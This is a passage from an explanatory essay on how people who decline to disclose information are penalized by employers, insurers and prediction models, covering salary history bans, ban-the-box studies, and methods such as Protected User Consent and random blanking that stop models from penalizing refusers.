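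To separate the effect of declining to answer from the effect of a missing answer, the researchers had participants rate three possible dates. One had answered every question, one had declined two, and one had two answers missing because of a supposed computer glitch. The questions this time were about good deeds, such as giving blood, so there was little to be ashamed of. Participants were most interested in the person who had answered everything, less interested in the one with the glitch, and least interested in the one who had declined.

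In another experiment, which used real money, one player received $5 and could send any part of it to a partner. The researchers tripled whatever the player sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Players sent less to partners they knew had declined to answer personal questions, and got less back as a result. The researchers had assigned partners at random to answer or decline, so declining revealed nothing about a partner's honesty. An employer who reacted this way would penalize applicants without learning anything useful.

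Applicants do not seem to expect the penalty. Other participants imagined that they sometimes smoked marijuana and were filling in an application for a job they really wanted. When asked whether they had ever done drugs, about 70 percent chose not to answer. Participants playing the employer were more interested in applicants who had said yes. John's explanation, which she called partly conjecture, is that people see the reaction at once when they admit something embarrassing but never see the trust they lose by staying quiet.

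According to Business Insider's *There's a simple but counterintuitive way to get everyone from potential employers*, applicants in that experiment could only say yes or decline to answer. Real applicants can also say no, and a false no about past drug use is hard to detect. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would have lied, or whether lying would have served them better than admitting drug use or declining to answer. The 89 percent is a poor guide to how often refusing to answer loses someone a job, because it comes from a forced choice and few of the participants can have been hiring for a real job.

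### When nobody asked the question

John stressed that her results apply where people expect an answer. An interviewer who never asks about drugs will not notice that an applicant didn't mention them.

Applicants decide for themselves what to include on a résumé, so résumés can be used to test whether employers assume the worst about missing information. Lane and Zhou (2022), in *Failure of Unravelling Theory?*, sent out 12,301 job applications that differed in what they revealed about degree classification, the overall grade of a university degree. Employers treated applicants who left it out more like those in the middle of the scale than like those with the lowest grade, which suggests they did not assume the worst.

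Employers may have overlooked the missing degree classification, much as the language models failed to notice gaps in a document. Or they may have noticed the omission and assumed that many people with decent degrees don't list theirs. Either way, applicants with poor degrees did better by leaving the classification out. They might do worse on a form that asked for it and let them decline to answer.

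### Volunteering a salary

Employers in the United States have long asked applicants what they earn now. Someone underpaid in one job can then be underpaid in the next, because the new employer bases its offer on the old salary. By January 2023, 21 states and 21 local governments had adopted some form of *salary history ban*, which forbids employers to ask. The main aim is to narrow pay gaps between men and women and between racial groups.

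In most places, though, applicants may still volunteer their salary and employers may use it. California forbids employers to rely even on a volunteered salary. Unraveling could therefore start with the best-paid applicants and undo a ban without any employer breaking it.

Whether an applicant's silence about pay is informative depends on how many people volunteer the information. A pilot survey, *Do Workers Comply with Salary History Bans?* (2020), found that 25 percent of American workers would always disclose their pay, 17 percent never would, and 58 percent would only if asked. *The Gender Disclosure Gap* (Agan, Cowgill and Gee, 2024) surveyed about 1,000 workers, half in November 2019 and half in May 2021, and found that 28 percent would always disclose, 19 percent never would, and 52 percent would only if asked. In that survey, 34 percent of men would volunteer their pay, compared with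 22 percent of women, and a gap of about 11 points remained after adjusting for salary, occupation, industry and education.

Workers also said how their choice would depend on other applicants. The table shows the percentage who would disclose.

| Other applicants who disclose | If own salary looks good | If own salary looks bad |
|---|---|---|
| none | 29% | 10% |
| at least 10 percent | 46% | 15% |
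| at least 25 percent | 51% | 17% |
| at least 50 percent | 65% | 26% |
| at least 75 percent | 75% | 39% |
| at least 90 percent | 86% | 64% |

Agan and colleagues conclude that 28 percent of workers volunteer their salary and another 47 percent would do so if enough rivals did. The figures in the table suggest that this would not make the ban collapse, because some of the 47 percent would disclose only if nearly everybody else did first. If half of all applicants have a salary that looks good, 20 percent disclose unprompted, which leads others to disclose and raises the total to 30 percent, then 34. The next group would disclose only if 50 percent did, so the total stays at 34 percent. Even if everyone began by disclosing, it would fall back to that level.

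This calculation assumes that people would act as they said they would in hypothetical job searches, and norms about volunteering pay can change. Volunteering rose by 6 to 8 percentage points in the 18 months between the two rounds of the survey. Agan and colleagues do not claim that the bans caused the rise. About the same share of workers would volunteer their pay whether or not the law allowed employers to ask, 26 percent against 30.

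The chain also depends on facts that employers can check. A payslip can prove a salary, but fewer than 6 percent of workers thought an employer was certain to check. Most said they would state their pay accurately anyway, and most of those who would lie said they would exaggerate it.

### What recruiters read into silence about pay

*Salary History and Employer Demand* (Agan, Cowgill and Gee, 2023) measures how withholding a salary affects job applicants. The researchers set up a fictitious firm with a software engineering job to fill, hired 256 real recruiters at their usual hourly rates, and gave each one eight fictitious applications, 2,048 in all. Some recruiters saw a form that asked for the applicant's current salary, and others saw one that didn't. The researchers randomly varied which applicants gave a salary and how high it was. When the form didn't ask, applicants who disclosed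 wrote their pay in a space for additional information.

For each applicant, the recruiters decided whether to recommend a callback and what salary to offer. They also estimated what competing employers would pay and stated the highest salary the firm should accept, which measures how good they thought the applicant was.

Applicants who gave a salary received offers about $7,300 (7.5 percent) higher than those who stayed silent. Recruiters treated silent applicants much like people who disclosed a salary near the 25th percentile for engineers at their current firm, rather than assuming they were the worst paid, so applicants below that percentile gained from silence.

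The penalty for silence was much larger for men. These are the averages before any adjustment:

| Applicant | Average offer | Recommended for a callback |
|---|---|---|
| Man, gave salary | $109,100 | 61% |
| Man, silent | $98,000 | 66% |
| Woman, gave salary | $98,900 | 64% |
| Woman, silent | $95,100 | 62% |

After adjustment, silence lowered a man's offer by about $10,800 and a woman's by about $3,900. The surveys suggest why. Women at every level of pay are less comfortable disclosing their salaries, so a woman's silence is weaker evidence of a low salary, and recruiters seem to have understood this without being told. A driver's refusal is likewise weaker evidence when many drivers simply dislike monitors.

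The last column of the table shows that men who did not give their salary were somewhat more likely to get a callback than men who did, although this comparison is imprecise. A clearer result is that, among applicants who disclosed salaries above $70,000, each extra $10,000 reduced the chance of a callback by 4 percentage points.

A high salary suggests that an applicant is able, but also that rivals will pay them well. For every extra dollar of disclosed pay, recruiters raised their estimate of competing offers by 77 cents but the highest salary they would pay by only 65 cents, so above a certain level an applicant looks too expensive. Silence about pay, unlike silence about driving, can therefore hide a figure that is either too low or too high. This is probably one reason recruiters placed silent applicants at the 25th percentile rather than at the bottom.

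The recruiters' reactions look more like price-setting than the distaste John's participants showed. If recruiters disliked silent applicants, we would expect them to call fewer back, but these applicants got lower offers and not clearly fewer callbacks. Perhaps professionals are less easily offended, or perhaps they think it reasonable to keep one's salary private.

The study covered only software engineers, at a time when good ones could expect several offers. Fourteen percent of the recruiters dropped out, and they were more likely to do so if no applicant had given a salary. The researchers suspect that judging people without that figure took more work. Because the applicants were fictitious, the study cannot show whether the recruiters were right about those who stayed silent.

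### When employers cannot see anyone's pay

In a different experiment, applicants could not choose whether to disclose their past wages. Barach and Horton (2020), in *How Do Employers Use Compensation History?*, studied an online marketplace where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. Employers could normally see what each applicant had earned per hour on earlier jobs there. For two weeks in late 2014, the platform hid these wages from half of about 5,900 employers, chosen at random.

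Employers who couldn't see past wages looked at about 7 percent more applicants and asked them more questions. The people they hired had average past wages 13 percent lower than those of people hired by other employers. When these workers bargained, they settled for about 9 percent more relative to their opening bids. These employers were also more likely to hire someone, and there was no sign that the work was worse, though the estimates of work quality are imprecise.

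Hiding applicants' past pay helped those who had earned low wages, but it took up more of employers' time. Once the platform restored the information, employers went back to their old way of screening, which suggests they did not find the savings worth the effort. The gains were largest among employers who had said in advance that they would consider less experienced workers.

The applicants did not know that their wages were hidden, so they had no reason to volunteer them, and employers could not infer anything from their not doing so. A publicly announced ban, however, gives well-paid applicants time to learn to volunteer theirs.

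Studies of actual bans compare places that passed them with places that did not, and the results are mixed. Barach and Horton cite early work by McNichols and Hanson, who found that women's pay rose substantially relative to men's after the bans in California and Massachusetts. Bessen, Meng and Denk (2020), in *Perpetuating Inequality*, found that people who changed jobs under a ban earned about 5 percent more than they otherwise would have, with gains of 8 percent for women and 13 percent for Black workers. But Agan and colleagues, who review this literature in *The Gender Disclosure Gap*, also include a study in which the gap between men and women widened. Some states passed other laws on women's pay around the same time, which makes it hard to tell what the bans did.

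A ban on asking can narrow the pay gap even though silence can cost an applicant money, because more applicants are silent under a ban. About 80 percent of workers disclose when employers ask, and 28 percent do when employers may not ask. If those who disclose earn $1,000 more than the average applicant in both cases, the silent 20 percent must earn $4,000 less than average when employers ask, while the silent 72 percent earn only about $390 less under a ban. An employer who understood this would hardly mark down a silent applicant when asking is banned.

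The recruiters in the audit reacted to silence in much the same way whether or not the form had asked, though they may have given it slightly more weight after a direct question. A ban could still narrow the gap in another way, by reducing the number of men who receive the large reward for disclosing.

Agan and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by combining the recruiters' decisions with the survey of who volunteers. In their simulation, a ban raised women's offers from 91 percent of men's to 97 percent. Men's offers fell by about $8,300, while the change for women was too small to distinguish from zero. The ban had no detectable effect on the gap in callbacks. A weaker ban, which lets employers ask after making a first offer, narrowed the pay gap less. The simulation assumes that nobody changes where they apply and that employers don't search harder, though employers in Barach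 and Horton's study did.

A right to withhold information does not always favor the group it might seem to help, because some groups use it more than others. *Information-Optional Policies and the Gender Concealment Gap* (Exley, Fisman and colleagues, 2024) studies two American universities that let students see their final grades and then replace any passing grade with "Credit", which did not count toward their average. Women hid fewer of their grades, and men gained nearly 50 percent more from the policy.

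### Criminal records and guessing by race

Salary bans at least leave applicants free to speak. The harder question is what employers do when they want a fact that nobody supplies.

Job applications in the United States often had a box to tick for people with a criminal record. Liu (2024) describes a 2003 experiment in which the sociologist Devah Pager sent white and Black college students to apply for the same jobs with similar résumés, some of which included a record. A record quickly ended most applicants' chances, and it hurt Black applicants more. To counter this, "ban the box" laws make employers wait until later in the hiring process to ask about a record.

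If an application form doesn't ask about criminal records, employers may guess who has one. Suppose an employer believes, rightly or wrongly, that 10 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants for a job have a record. If the form asks, the employer doesn't have to rely on either figure to judge an applicant who truthfully answers "no." Without the question, an employer who wants to avoid people with records may turn away Black applicants who have none.

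Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, studied laws that bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They sent about 15,000 fictitious online applications from young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after those places adopted the laws. At employers that removed the question, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43 percent more after it.

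Doleac and Hansen (2020) looked at employment instead of callbacks. They estimated that the laws lowered the chance of having a job by 3.4 percentage points for young Black men without a college degree.

That finding has not held up as well. Burton and Wasser corrected mistakes in how the study had dated and classified the laws. After the corrections, one government survey still gave a similar estimate, but a much larger survey no longer showed a detectable effect. Kaestner and Wang (2024) also reexamined the question and found no consistent effect on the employment of young, less educated men of any racial group.

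The two kinds of evidence can both be right. Agan and Starr measured the first decision of particular employers, and a man rejected by one may find work with another, or with a firm that never had the box. Their result is good evidence that some employers replaced the missing answer with a guess based on race, but the case that this reduced Black men's employment overall is now weak.

Drug testing is a parallel case where employers gained information. Nearly half of American employers test applicants or workers, according to Wozniak's *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment* (2014). Wozniak compared states as their testing laws changed and found that laws favoring tests raised Black employment in industries that test by 7 to 30 percent. Without a test, employers seem to have assumed that Black applicants were more likely to use drugs, and Black applicants who did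 not use drugs had no way to prove it.

In both cases, the people harmed by the missing answer had nothing to hide. An applicant without a criminal record could in principle say so on a résumé, much as well-paid workers volunteer their salaries, but an employer may find that odd.

### Declining an AI interview

Many employers now use AI to conduct first interviews, which gives applicants something new to refuse. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) provides the best evidence on who refuses. The researchers randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardized test.

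Of the applicants who had a choice, 78 percent chose the AI. Those with lower test scores were more likely to choose it, so asking for a human was, if anything, a mildly good sign. But as with the borrowers at Auxmoney, the employer already had the scores. It would learn something new from the choice only if people who decline the AI do better or worse in the job than others with the same score, and the preference for AI among low scorers doesn't show whether they do. Among applicants whom the researchers assigned to the AI without a choice, about 5 percent ended the call because they did not want to talk to a machine.

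Those applicants faced a different decision from the ones who could pick a human. When an employer offers another route, applicants lose little by declining the AI and probably reveal little. When the AI interview is the only route, an applicant who hangs up leaves the employer with no interview to assess, and the employer can drop the application without drawing any conclusion about why the applicant hung up. Evidence is scarce on how often employers do this, or whether they mark down people who ask for a human.

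## Training a model to disregard the refusal

A prediction model is easier to retrain than a recruiter who distrusts a blank answer, because whoever trains the model chooses the records it learns from. Leemann and colleagues measured how much ordinary models lower the scores of people who refuse, and also worked out how to train a model that gives the refusal no weight.

### What the model may not learn

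When someone refuses, the model must base its prediction on the required information alone. That is not enough, because an insurer could fit one formula to sharers and another to refusers. The refusers' formula might use only age and address and still charge the 60 first-round refusers $800, because the insurer fitted it to their claims. Leemann and colleagues therefore also require the model's average error on refusers to be no smaller than that of the best model trained on everyone's required information.

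The rationale for limiting a model's accuracy, perverse as that sounds, is that the model can get its error below the floor only by using information about refusers as a group, which they never agreed to give.

The floor alone would protect refusers badly. The first-round refusers cost $800 on average, so a price of $600 misses their average by $200. A price of $1,000 misses it by the same amount, so it passes too. The real protection comes from the specific rule that Leemann and colleagues recommend, *Protected User Consent* (PUC):

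refuser's estimate = E[cost | required information]

sharer's estimate = E[cost | required information, shared, value of the shared fact]

Under PUC, an insurer treats a refuser as the average person with the same required information. Leemann and colleagues prove that no model meeting their requirement has a smaller average error, though in the driver example the $1,000 price would have the same average error. A perfectly fitted PUC model also never does worse overall than a model without the optional field, since both make the same predictions for refusers and PUC uses more information about sharers.

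In the example of the 100 drivers, the price for drivers who stay silent remains $600, so only the $200 and $400 groups share, and the insurer collects less than it pays out.

Another of their theorems covers people who share only when it lowers their price. PUC again has the smallest error, but the theorem assumes that the insurer charges refusers E[cost | required information]. An insurer that has accepted this restriction can use the theorem to price everyone else, but the theorem isn't a reason to accept the restriction.

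### Why the usual fairness rules do not work

A developer could treat refusers as a protected group and apply one of the many existing definitions of fair treatment between groups.

Some definitions of fairness require equal error rates. *Equalized odds*, for example, requires a model to make wrongly favorable predictions equally often for sharers and refusers, and to do the same for wrongly unfavorable ones. But sharers gave their data to get a more accurate prediction, and the model could usually meet this requirement only by not fully using that data.

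Other definitions require equal outcomes, such as *conditional statistical parity*, which requires sharers and refusers who gave the same required information to get the same prediction on average. The first-round sharers pay $300 on average, so the refusers would have to pay $300 on average too. The table compares this rule with the alternatives. The error is the average squared gap between a driver's price and their group's expected cost.

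| How the insurer sets prices | Refusers pay | Error over all 100 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Never uses the driving record | $600 | 80,000 |
| Trains a model in the ordinary way | $800 | 16,000 |
| Applies conditional statistical parity | $300 | 166,000 |
| Applies PUC | $600 | 40,000 |

Parity makes the prices less accurate than they would be if the insurer had never asked for the record, and Leemann and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. They also enforced equalized odds in one model and the simpler form of parity in another, using artificial data. Both models could still penalize refusers relative to the information those people had supplied.

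### Copying the sharers' records

The method changes only the training data. For each person who shared, the insurer adds a second copy of the record with the optional field blank and the outcome unchanged. It then trains any type of model in the usual way.

Of the three health insurance customers with the same state and plan, one refused to share a fitness score. Copying turns their three rows into five.

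| Fitness score | Yearly cost | Row |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | $3,000 | original |
| blank | $3,000 | copy |
| 92% | $5,000 | original |
| blank | $5,000 | copy |
| blank | $64,000 | original |

The three records with blank scores average $24,000, so a flexible model now predicts $24,000 for the next refuser instead of $64,000. Its predictions for the two sharers stay the same because the copies all have blank scores.

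A decision tree can still spot a blank as easily as before. That is why deleting the "missing" flag fails, but spotting blanks does no harm here because the blank rows now represent everybody. In the drivers' file, the 60 refusers and 40 blanked copies together cost $600 on average.

For a single optional field, the insurer could get the same result by training one model on everyone's required information and another on the sharers' full records. Copying becomes more useful when there are several optional fields and people share some of them.

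### Several optional fields

If a driver discloses mileage but withholds braking data, PUC bases the estimate on everyone with the same required information who disclosed the same mileage, whether or not they disclosed braking data. In general, PUC compares a person with everyone who disclosed at least the same facts.

A record with *k* shared fields has 2^*k* versions, one for every way of blanking some or none of them. If a driver shared three readings, the record has eight versions, including the original. In tests with two to five optional fields, adding all the versions made the training files 2.2 to 7.9 times as large.

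To avoid this growth, the insurer can draw records at random with weight 2^*k*, where *k* is the number of shared fields, and then blank each shared field with probability one half. It draws the driver with three readings eight times as often as a driver with none, and the random blanking spreads those draws evenly over the eight versions, so every version of every record counts equally.

The harder problem is having data from enough people. Three optional fields can be present or absent in eight patterns, and ten fields in 1,024. Leemann and colleagues prove that the average squared gap between a trained model and exact PUC is at most proportional to 2^*r*/*N*, for *r* optional fields and *N* records, so each extra field at least doubles the number of records needed for the same guarantee. This bound is a worst case for a very simple method that averages identical records, and the standard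 models they tried usually did better. Even so, they limited their tests to five fields to keep an average of at least 150 records per pattern.

### Effects on refusers and on accuracy

The method gave refusers nearly the same predictions as a model that never used the field. On the COMPAS reoffending data, the protected model made favorable predictions for 51.3 percent of people whose field was blank, compared with 51.2 percent for the model without the field and 32.9 percent under ordinary training. In all five datasets with yes-or-no predictions, the protected model's rate of favorable predictions for refusers was within one percentage point of the rate for the model without the field. In the three datasets with numerical predictions, its average prediction for refusers was 0.1, 1.2 and 3.8 percent higher than that model's.

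People who shared the field kept nearly all the accuracy benefit of sharing it. On COMPAS, their error rate was 42.0 percent without the field, 36.9 percent with protection and 36.8 percent under ordinary training.

Leemann and colleagues then made the problem harder by blanking the field for everyone who would have been worse off revealing it. The table gives error rates for the whole population. The last column shows how much of the improvement from ordinary training remained after protection.

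| Dataset | Field never used | Protected | Ordinary training | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 29.3% | 26.6% | 23.4% | 46% |
| COMPAS | 42.9% | 40.9% | 36.7% | 33% |
| Adult (income) | 16.1% | 15.9% | 14.9% | 9% |

Protection reduces accuracy considerably when people withhold strategically, because the model has to ignore a very informative blank. The column for ordinary training also shows results only before people respond to the new model. People in the experiment withheld on the assumption that refusing would get them the old prediction. Once a model penalizes refusal, some of them would do better to share, and the data would change.

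PUC is guaranteed never to do worse than leaving the field out if the model is perfectly fitted, but real models sometimes did worse. When Leemann and colleagues used the extra trees method to predict California house prices with four optional fields, the protected model's error was 35 percent higher than that of a model without those fields. With ordinary training, the error was still 20 percent higher, so the optional fields themselves seem to have caused some of the increase.

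Very simple models can also overshoot and reward refusal. With shallow trees, favorable COMPAS predictions for refusers rose from 65.8 percent without the field to 80.0 percent with protection. The software stored a blank as zero, and a tree with only a few splits may not distinguish a refuser from someone with no prior offenses.

### Where the protection runs out

PUC lets the insurer use required information freely, including answers that correlate with refusing. Suppose the insurer adds a compulsory question about owning a recent smartphone, and 30 of the 40 sharers say yes but only 15 of the 60 refusers do. Suppose the answer is otherwise unrelated to driving. An applicant who says no now pays the average cost of 10 sharers and 45 refusers, which is $709, while one who says yes pays $467. Three quarters of the refusers therefore pay $109 more than before, even though the insurer has followed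 PUC exactly.

Actuaries have a similar problem when ordinary rating factors act as proxies for a sensitive attribute. One response is the "discrimination-free premium", which *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) extends to insurers that never see the attribute. It averages the groups' costs, weighting each group by its share of the whole population even when an applicant's other answers suggest which group they belong to. Applied to refusal, it would charge every refuser $600 (0.4 × $300 + 0.6 × $800), with or without a smartphone. The insurer would have to record who refused in order to remove the effect of refusal from the price.

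Training the model to disregard a refusal also doesn't protect applicants from an underwriter or loan officer who can see the blank and override the model. *The Value of Context* (2024) includes a model of a human evaluator who judges people partly by which facts they chose to reveal. John's experiments suggest that some evaluators would go further and hold the refusal itself against the person.

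Leemann and colleagues also assume that sharing does not change the outcome, which is false for car monitors. Jin and Vasserman found that drivers made about 30 percent fewer claims while monitored. In the version of the example where 15 drivers share, suppose monitoring cuts their cost from $484 to $339. The blanked copies have the lower cost, so PUC charges refusers about $578, compared with $600 without any program. Refusers gain a little from other people's careful driving. They would lose if sharing raised costs, as it might if a health check led to more treatment. An insurer could avoid this by setting refusers' prices from claims made while nobody was monitored, but those records would become more outdated every year.

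The method also needs outcomes for refusers, and a lender that has always rejected them has none. The only records with blanks would then be copies of sharers' records, so the model would predict that refusers are as safe as sharers.

The tests also involved no real refusals, and a formula generated most of the blanks. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) notes that disadvantaged people may leave out information they expect others to use against them. Omissions made for that reason may not follow a simple formula. According to *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), which concerns applicants who volunteer sensitive facts for bias checks on hiring software, nobody can test from the data alone whether disclosure depends on the withheld fact.

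I think this matters less for PUC than for most methods of handling missing data. The copying works whatever people's reasons for refusing, because it doesn't estimate the withheld value. But real refusals would change the size of the effects. If refusing is only weakly related to the withheld fact, as in Lin's survey, both the penalty and the accuracy lost by removing it would be smaller than in these tests.

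### Making sure that withholding never pays

Under PUC, the $1,000 drivers still gain $400 by staying silent. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) tries to remove such gains. It calls a model that accepts or rejects people *truthful* if nobody can turn a rejection into an acceptance by withholding information.

Their main example is a college that accepts either the SAT or the ACT. An applicant with a high ACT score and a low SAT score can submit only the ACT, and then looks exactly like someone who never took the SAT, so the college has to accept both or reject both. With the numbers in the example, it makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting both, although it would like to admit those who took only the ACT.

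The paper describes three ways to build a truthful model. The simplest adapts logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted facts to get a score. It codes every fact as zero or more, allows no negative weights and counts a blank as zero, so leaving something out can never raise the score. The second combines several small models, each of which requires particular fields and rejects anyone who lacks them. The combined model accepts an applicant if any small model does. The third finds the accept-or-reject rule with the fewest errors on past records, but it works poorly when there are many fields and few records match.

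Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested these methods on credit data from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. They deleted a random fifth of the values to imitate data missing for innocent reasons. On the Taiwanese data, with all the fields included and numbers grouped into ranges, ordinary logistic regression was right 69.7 percent of the time when applicants reported everything and 50.1 percent when they withheld whatever hurt them. The truthful version was right 66.7 percent of the time in both cases. It did not have this advantage in every test. In the Australian data with four fields, ordinary regression fell only from 79.6 to 79.1 percent, because filling the blanks with averages already gave applicants little reason to withhold.

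For the 100 drivers, a truthful pricing rule could never charge a refuser less than $1,000, because the most expensive drivers would then gain by refusing. Unraveling eventually leads to the same price, but this rule sets it on the first day. Leemann and colleagues object to this kind of rule because it treats every refuser as if they had the worst possible value, which in effect forces people to share. They argue that a firm that wants to force sharing should say so and make the field compulsory.

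A model that uses the optional field cannot ensure both that refusing never helps and that refusing never hurts. If refusing never helps, refusers do no better than the worst-treated sharer with the same required information, and if it never hurts, they do at least as well as the best-treated one. Both can hold only if the model gives all these people the same answer. Krishnaswamy and colleagues accept that their methods may harm people with more missing data, such as immigrants with no credit history. They add that if someone could be accepted with no information, everybody could be accepted by withholding everything. This argument is good for a lender that needs some evidence of ability to repay, but much weaker for a fitness app that most customers managed without until recently.

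### A promise of accuracy

In *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) offer people who opt out a different guarantee, that each group's predictions will be at least as accurate as those of a generic model trained without the personal data. Before deciding, people can also see how much accuracy they would gain by sharing their data.

Disregarding the refusal is useful where personal data can make predictions worse. In one example, a model that uses age and sex cuts errors among 101 people from 50 to 24, but all 24 are older women, whom the generic model had classified correctly. If those women can opt out, nobody is misclassified. Guessing their age and sex would break the promise of the opt-out, because an accurate guess would bring back the bad predictions.

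The same guarantee would not protect the drivers. Refusers cost $800 on average, so charging them $800 is more accurate than charging them $600, and the guarantee allows it. PUC forbids that gain in accuracy. Joren and colleagues say their approach assumes people want accurate predictions, as a patient asking about the risk of an illness usually does. It doesn't suit cases where some people would rather have a favorable mistake, such as insurance.

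### Later work and ways to check

Since 2024, researchers have used similar techniques mostly for reliability. *MIRRAMS* (2025) blanks extra values during training so that a model still works if different fields are missing later. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) trains models to rely less on fields that are often empty. This may reduce a refusal penalty, but it isn't guaranteed to remove it.

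*Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) argues on practical grounds for ignoring the pattern of blanks. A prediction that uses the pattern is more accurate as long as the reasons for the blanks stay the same. If those reasons change, the resulting loss of accuracy can cancel the gain, while a prediction that ignores the pattern is unaffected. The reasons for refusing are likely to change. In the driver example, a different group refused each time the silent price rose, but the average cost of all 100 drivers stayed at $600.

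The conference version of the PUC paper appeared in March 2024, and Leemann and colleagues published their code, so a firm could try the method cheaply. No insurer or lender appears to have announced using it.

There also seems to be no standard tool for checking a firm's claim to ignore refusals. For models that use the pattern of missing fields, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting results separately for each pattern, testing on patterns that were rare in training, and checking what changes when developers remove the "missing" flags and the default branches that decision trees use for blanks. These tests can show that a model responds to blanks, but not whether refusers are worse off as a result.

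An auditor could use the method from Leemann and colleagues' experiments, training a model on everyone's required information and comparing its predictions for refusers with the firm's. An average difference well beyond the margin of error would suggest a penalty or a reward for refusing. The auditor would need outcomes for both sharers and refusers, which usually only the firm has.

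## Concealing who refused

An insurer that follows PUC still knows who refused, so its customers have to trust it not to use that knowledge. They would not need to trust the insurer if it received only a blank and could not tell whether the customer had deliberately withheld the information.

### Blanking data at random

Suppose an independent body runs the car monitors. It collects readings from every driver who agrees to share, picks half of those drivers at random, and deletes their readings before the file goes to the insurer. The insurer sees a record or a blank for each driver, and isn't told whether a driver with a blank refused or had their readings deleted.

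Of the 100 applicants, the 60 drivers in the $200, $400 and $600 groups agree to share, but 30 of them end up with a blank anyway. The 40 drivers in the $800 and $1,000 groups refuse. The 70 drivers with blanks cost the insurer $48,000, so the silent price settles at about $686 each. An $800 driver has no reason to agree, because refusing guarantees the $686 price, while agreeing brings an even chance of paying $800 instead.

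The price is the same as when half of every group had cars too old for a monitor, because the insurer sees the same mixture of blanks. The table shows what each group pays on average.

| Expected yearly cost | No offer | Ordinary sharing | Half of shared records deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $600 | $200 | $443 |
| $400 | $600 | $400 | $543 |
| $600 | $600 | $600 | $643 |
| $800 | $600 | $800 | $686 |
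| $1,000 | $600 | $1,000 | $686 |

Compared with ordinary sharing, random blanking moves about $8,600 a year from the 60 safest drivers to the 40 most dangerous. The $600 drivers pay more on average than they would under ordinary sharing or if the insurer had never made the offer. Refusers still pay $86 more than they would without the offer. Deleting 90 percent of the records would cut that difference to $13, but then only 6 of the 60 willing drivers would get a price based on their own driving.

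Safe drivers would have good reason to get around the arrangement. A $200 driver pays $443 on average, so a rival insurer whose monitors delete nothing could attract all of these drivers with any price in between. A driver with a blank record could also send in dashcam footage. Unless a rule prevents both, the safest drivers leave the silent group and the chain starts again.

The body must also draw only once for each driver. If it drew afresh every month, only one willing driver in 4,096 would have 12 blanks in a row, so the insurer could be nearly certain that anyone with 12 blanks had refused. But with a single draw, the unlucky safe drivers pay the silent price for as long as they stay.

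A default setting can hide refusers without deleting anything. Suppose every car comes with a monitor that is switched off, and half the drivers in each group never touch the switch. Their blanks look the same as the refusers' blanks, so the silent price is again $686. If the monitors come switched on, the same inattentive drivers share their data automatically. Every blank then comes from a driver who turned the monitor off, so the chain runs to its end and the silent price is $1,000.

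### What differential privacy can hide

The best-known mathematical tool for hiding people in data is *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's record can change what a system publishes. The limit depends on a number called ε (epsilon). For every possible result, and whatever one person's record contains,

probability of the result ≤ e^ε × probability of the same result if that person's record were different.

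When ε is 0.1, changing one person's record can make a result at most about 10.5 percent more likely.

Suppose a regulator wants to publish how many of the 100 applicants refused monitoring, and the true number is 20. Anyone who knew what the other 99 had chosen could work out the last person's choice from the exact figure, so the regulator adds a random error before publishing. With ε at 0.1, the standard method produces an average error of 10, so the published figure might be 12 or 31. An error of that size makes the figure nearly useless for 100 people but hardly matters for a million drivers.

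Ghosh and Roth point out in *Selling Privacy at Auction* (2010) that the guarantee extends to whatever anyone later does with the published result. For example, a person's chance of being denied health insurance can rise by no more than a factor of e^ε.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers decisions based solely on the published result, but an insurer also looks at the application itself. It could train its pricing model under differential privacy on a million drivers and still learn that refusers cost more than average, because no single record has much influence on that average. The model would hide whether any particular driver's record was in the training data, but it would still add a surcharge for the next applicant who refused.

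If the limit applied to each applicant's own quote, the quote could hardly depend on how that person drove. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a driver with a terrible record has a 50 percent chance of a $1,000 quote. A driver with a perfect record would then have at least a 45 percent chance of the same quote.

### Learning from a missing record

Some systems protect only the people who ask for protection and publish everyone else's data unchanged. Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues (2017), in *One-sided Differential Privacy*, describe how this fails. A smart building tracks people's locations and lets them find one another, but it keeps one place secret, the smokers' lounge. Alice asks where Bob is. If the system returns nothing, or returns a message that it cannot answer, Alice knows Bob is in the smokers' lounge.

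Doudalis and colleagues call this an *exclusion attack*. The same thing happens when a firm publishes the records of everyone who consented, because the gaps identify the people who did not. The researchers cite work linking privacy preferences to income, age and political views, so even the fact that someone opted out reveals something about them.

Letting people choose their own level of protection doesn't hide who refused. *Personalized differential privacy* gives each person their own ε but treats those settings as public. It allows a system to drop the records of everyone with a strict setting and publish the rest exactly, which again exposes the people left out.

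Doudalis and colleagues propose random blanking, which withholds every sensitive record and also withholds each ordinary record with probability e^−ε. It releases about 63 percent of the ordinary records when ε is 1 and about 9.5 percent when ε is 0.1. The half-and-half deletion in the driver example corresponds to an ε of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

An observer who sees a gap can provably raise the odds that the person has a particular sensitive value, compared with any other value, by at most a factor of e^ε. In the driver example that factor is 2. Before the offer, the odds that a given driver belonged to the $800 or $1,000 group were 40 to 60. Among drivers with a blank they are 40 to 30, exactly twice as high. The protection weakens with repetition because the ε values of successive releases add up, so 12 monthly draws raise the factor to 4,096.

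The proof assumes that the observer knows of no connection between one person's record and the others. If Bob always takes his breaks with Carol, and the system shows Carol walking to the door of the lounge, a random gap in Bob's record will not protect him.

Doudalis and colleagues tested the method on nine months of Wi-Fi records from a university building, covering 16,000 people. Classifiers trained on the records it released were nearly as accurate as ones trained without any privacy protection, while a classifier trained under ordinary differential privacy did about as well as one that had never seen the data. A researcher studying patterns in how people move loses little when a third of the records are missing, but an insurance customer whose good record is missing loses the discount.

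### When the asking price reveals the answer

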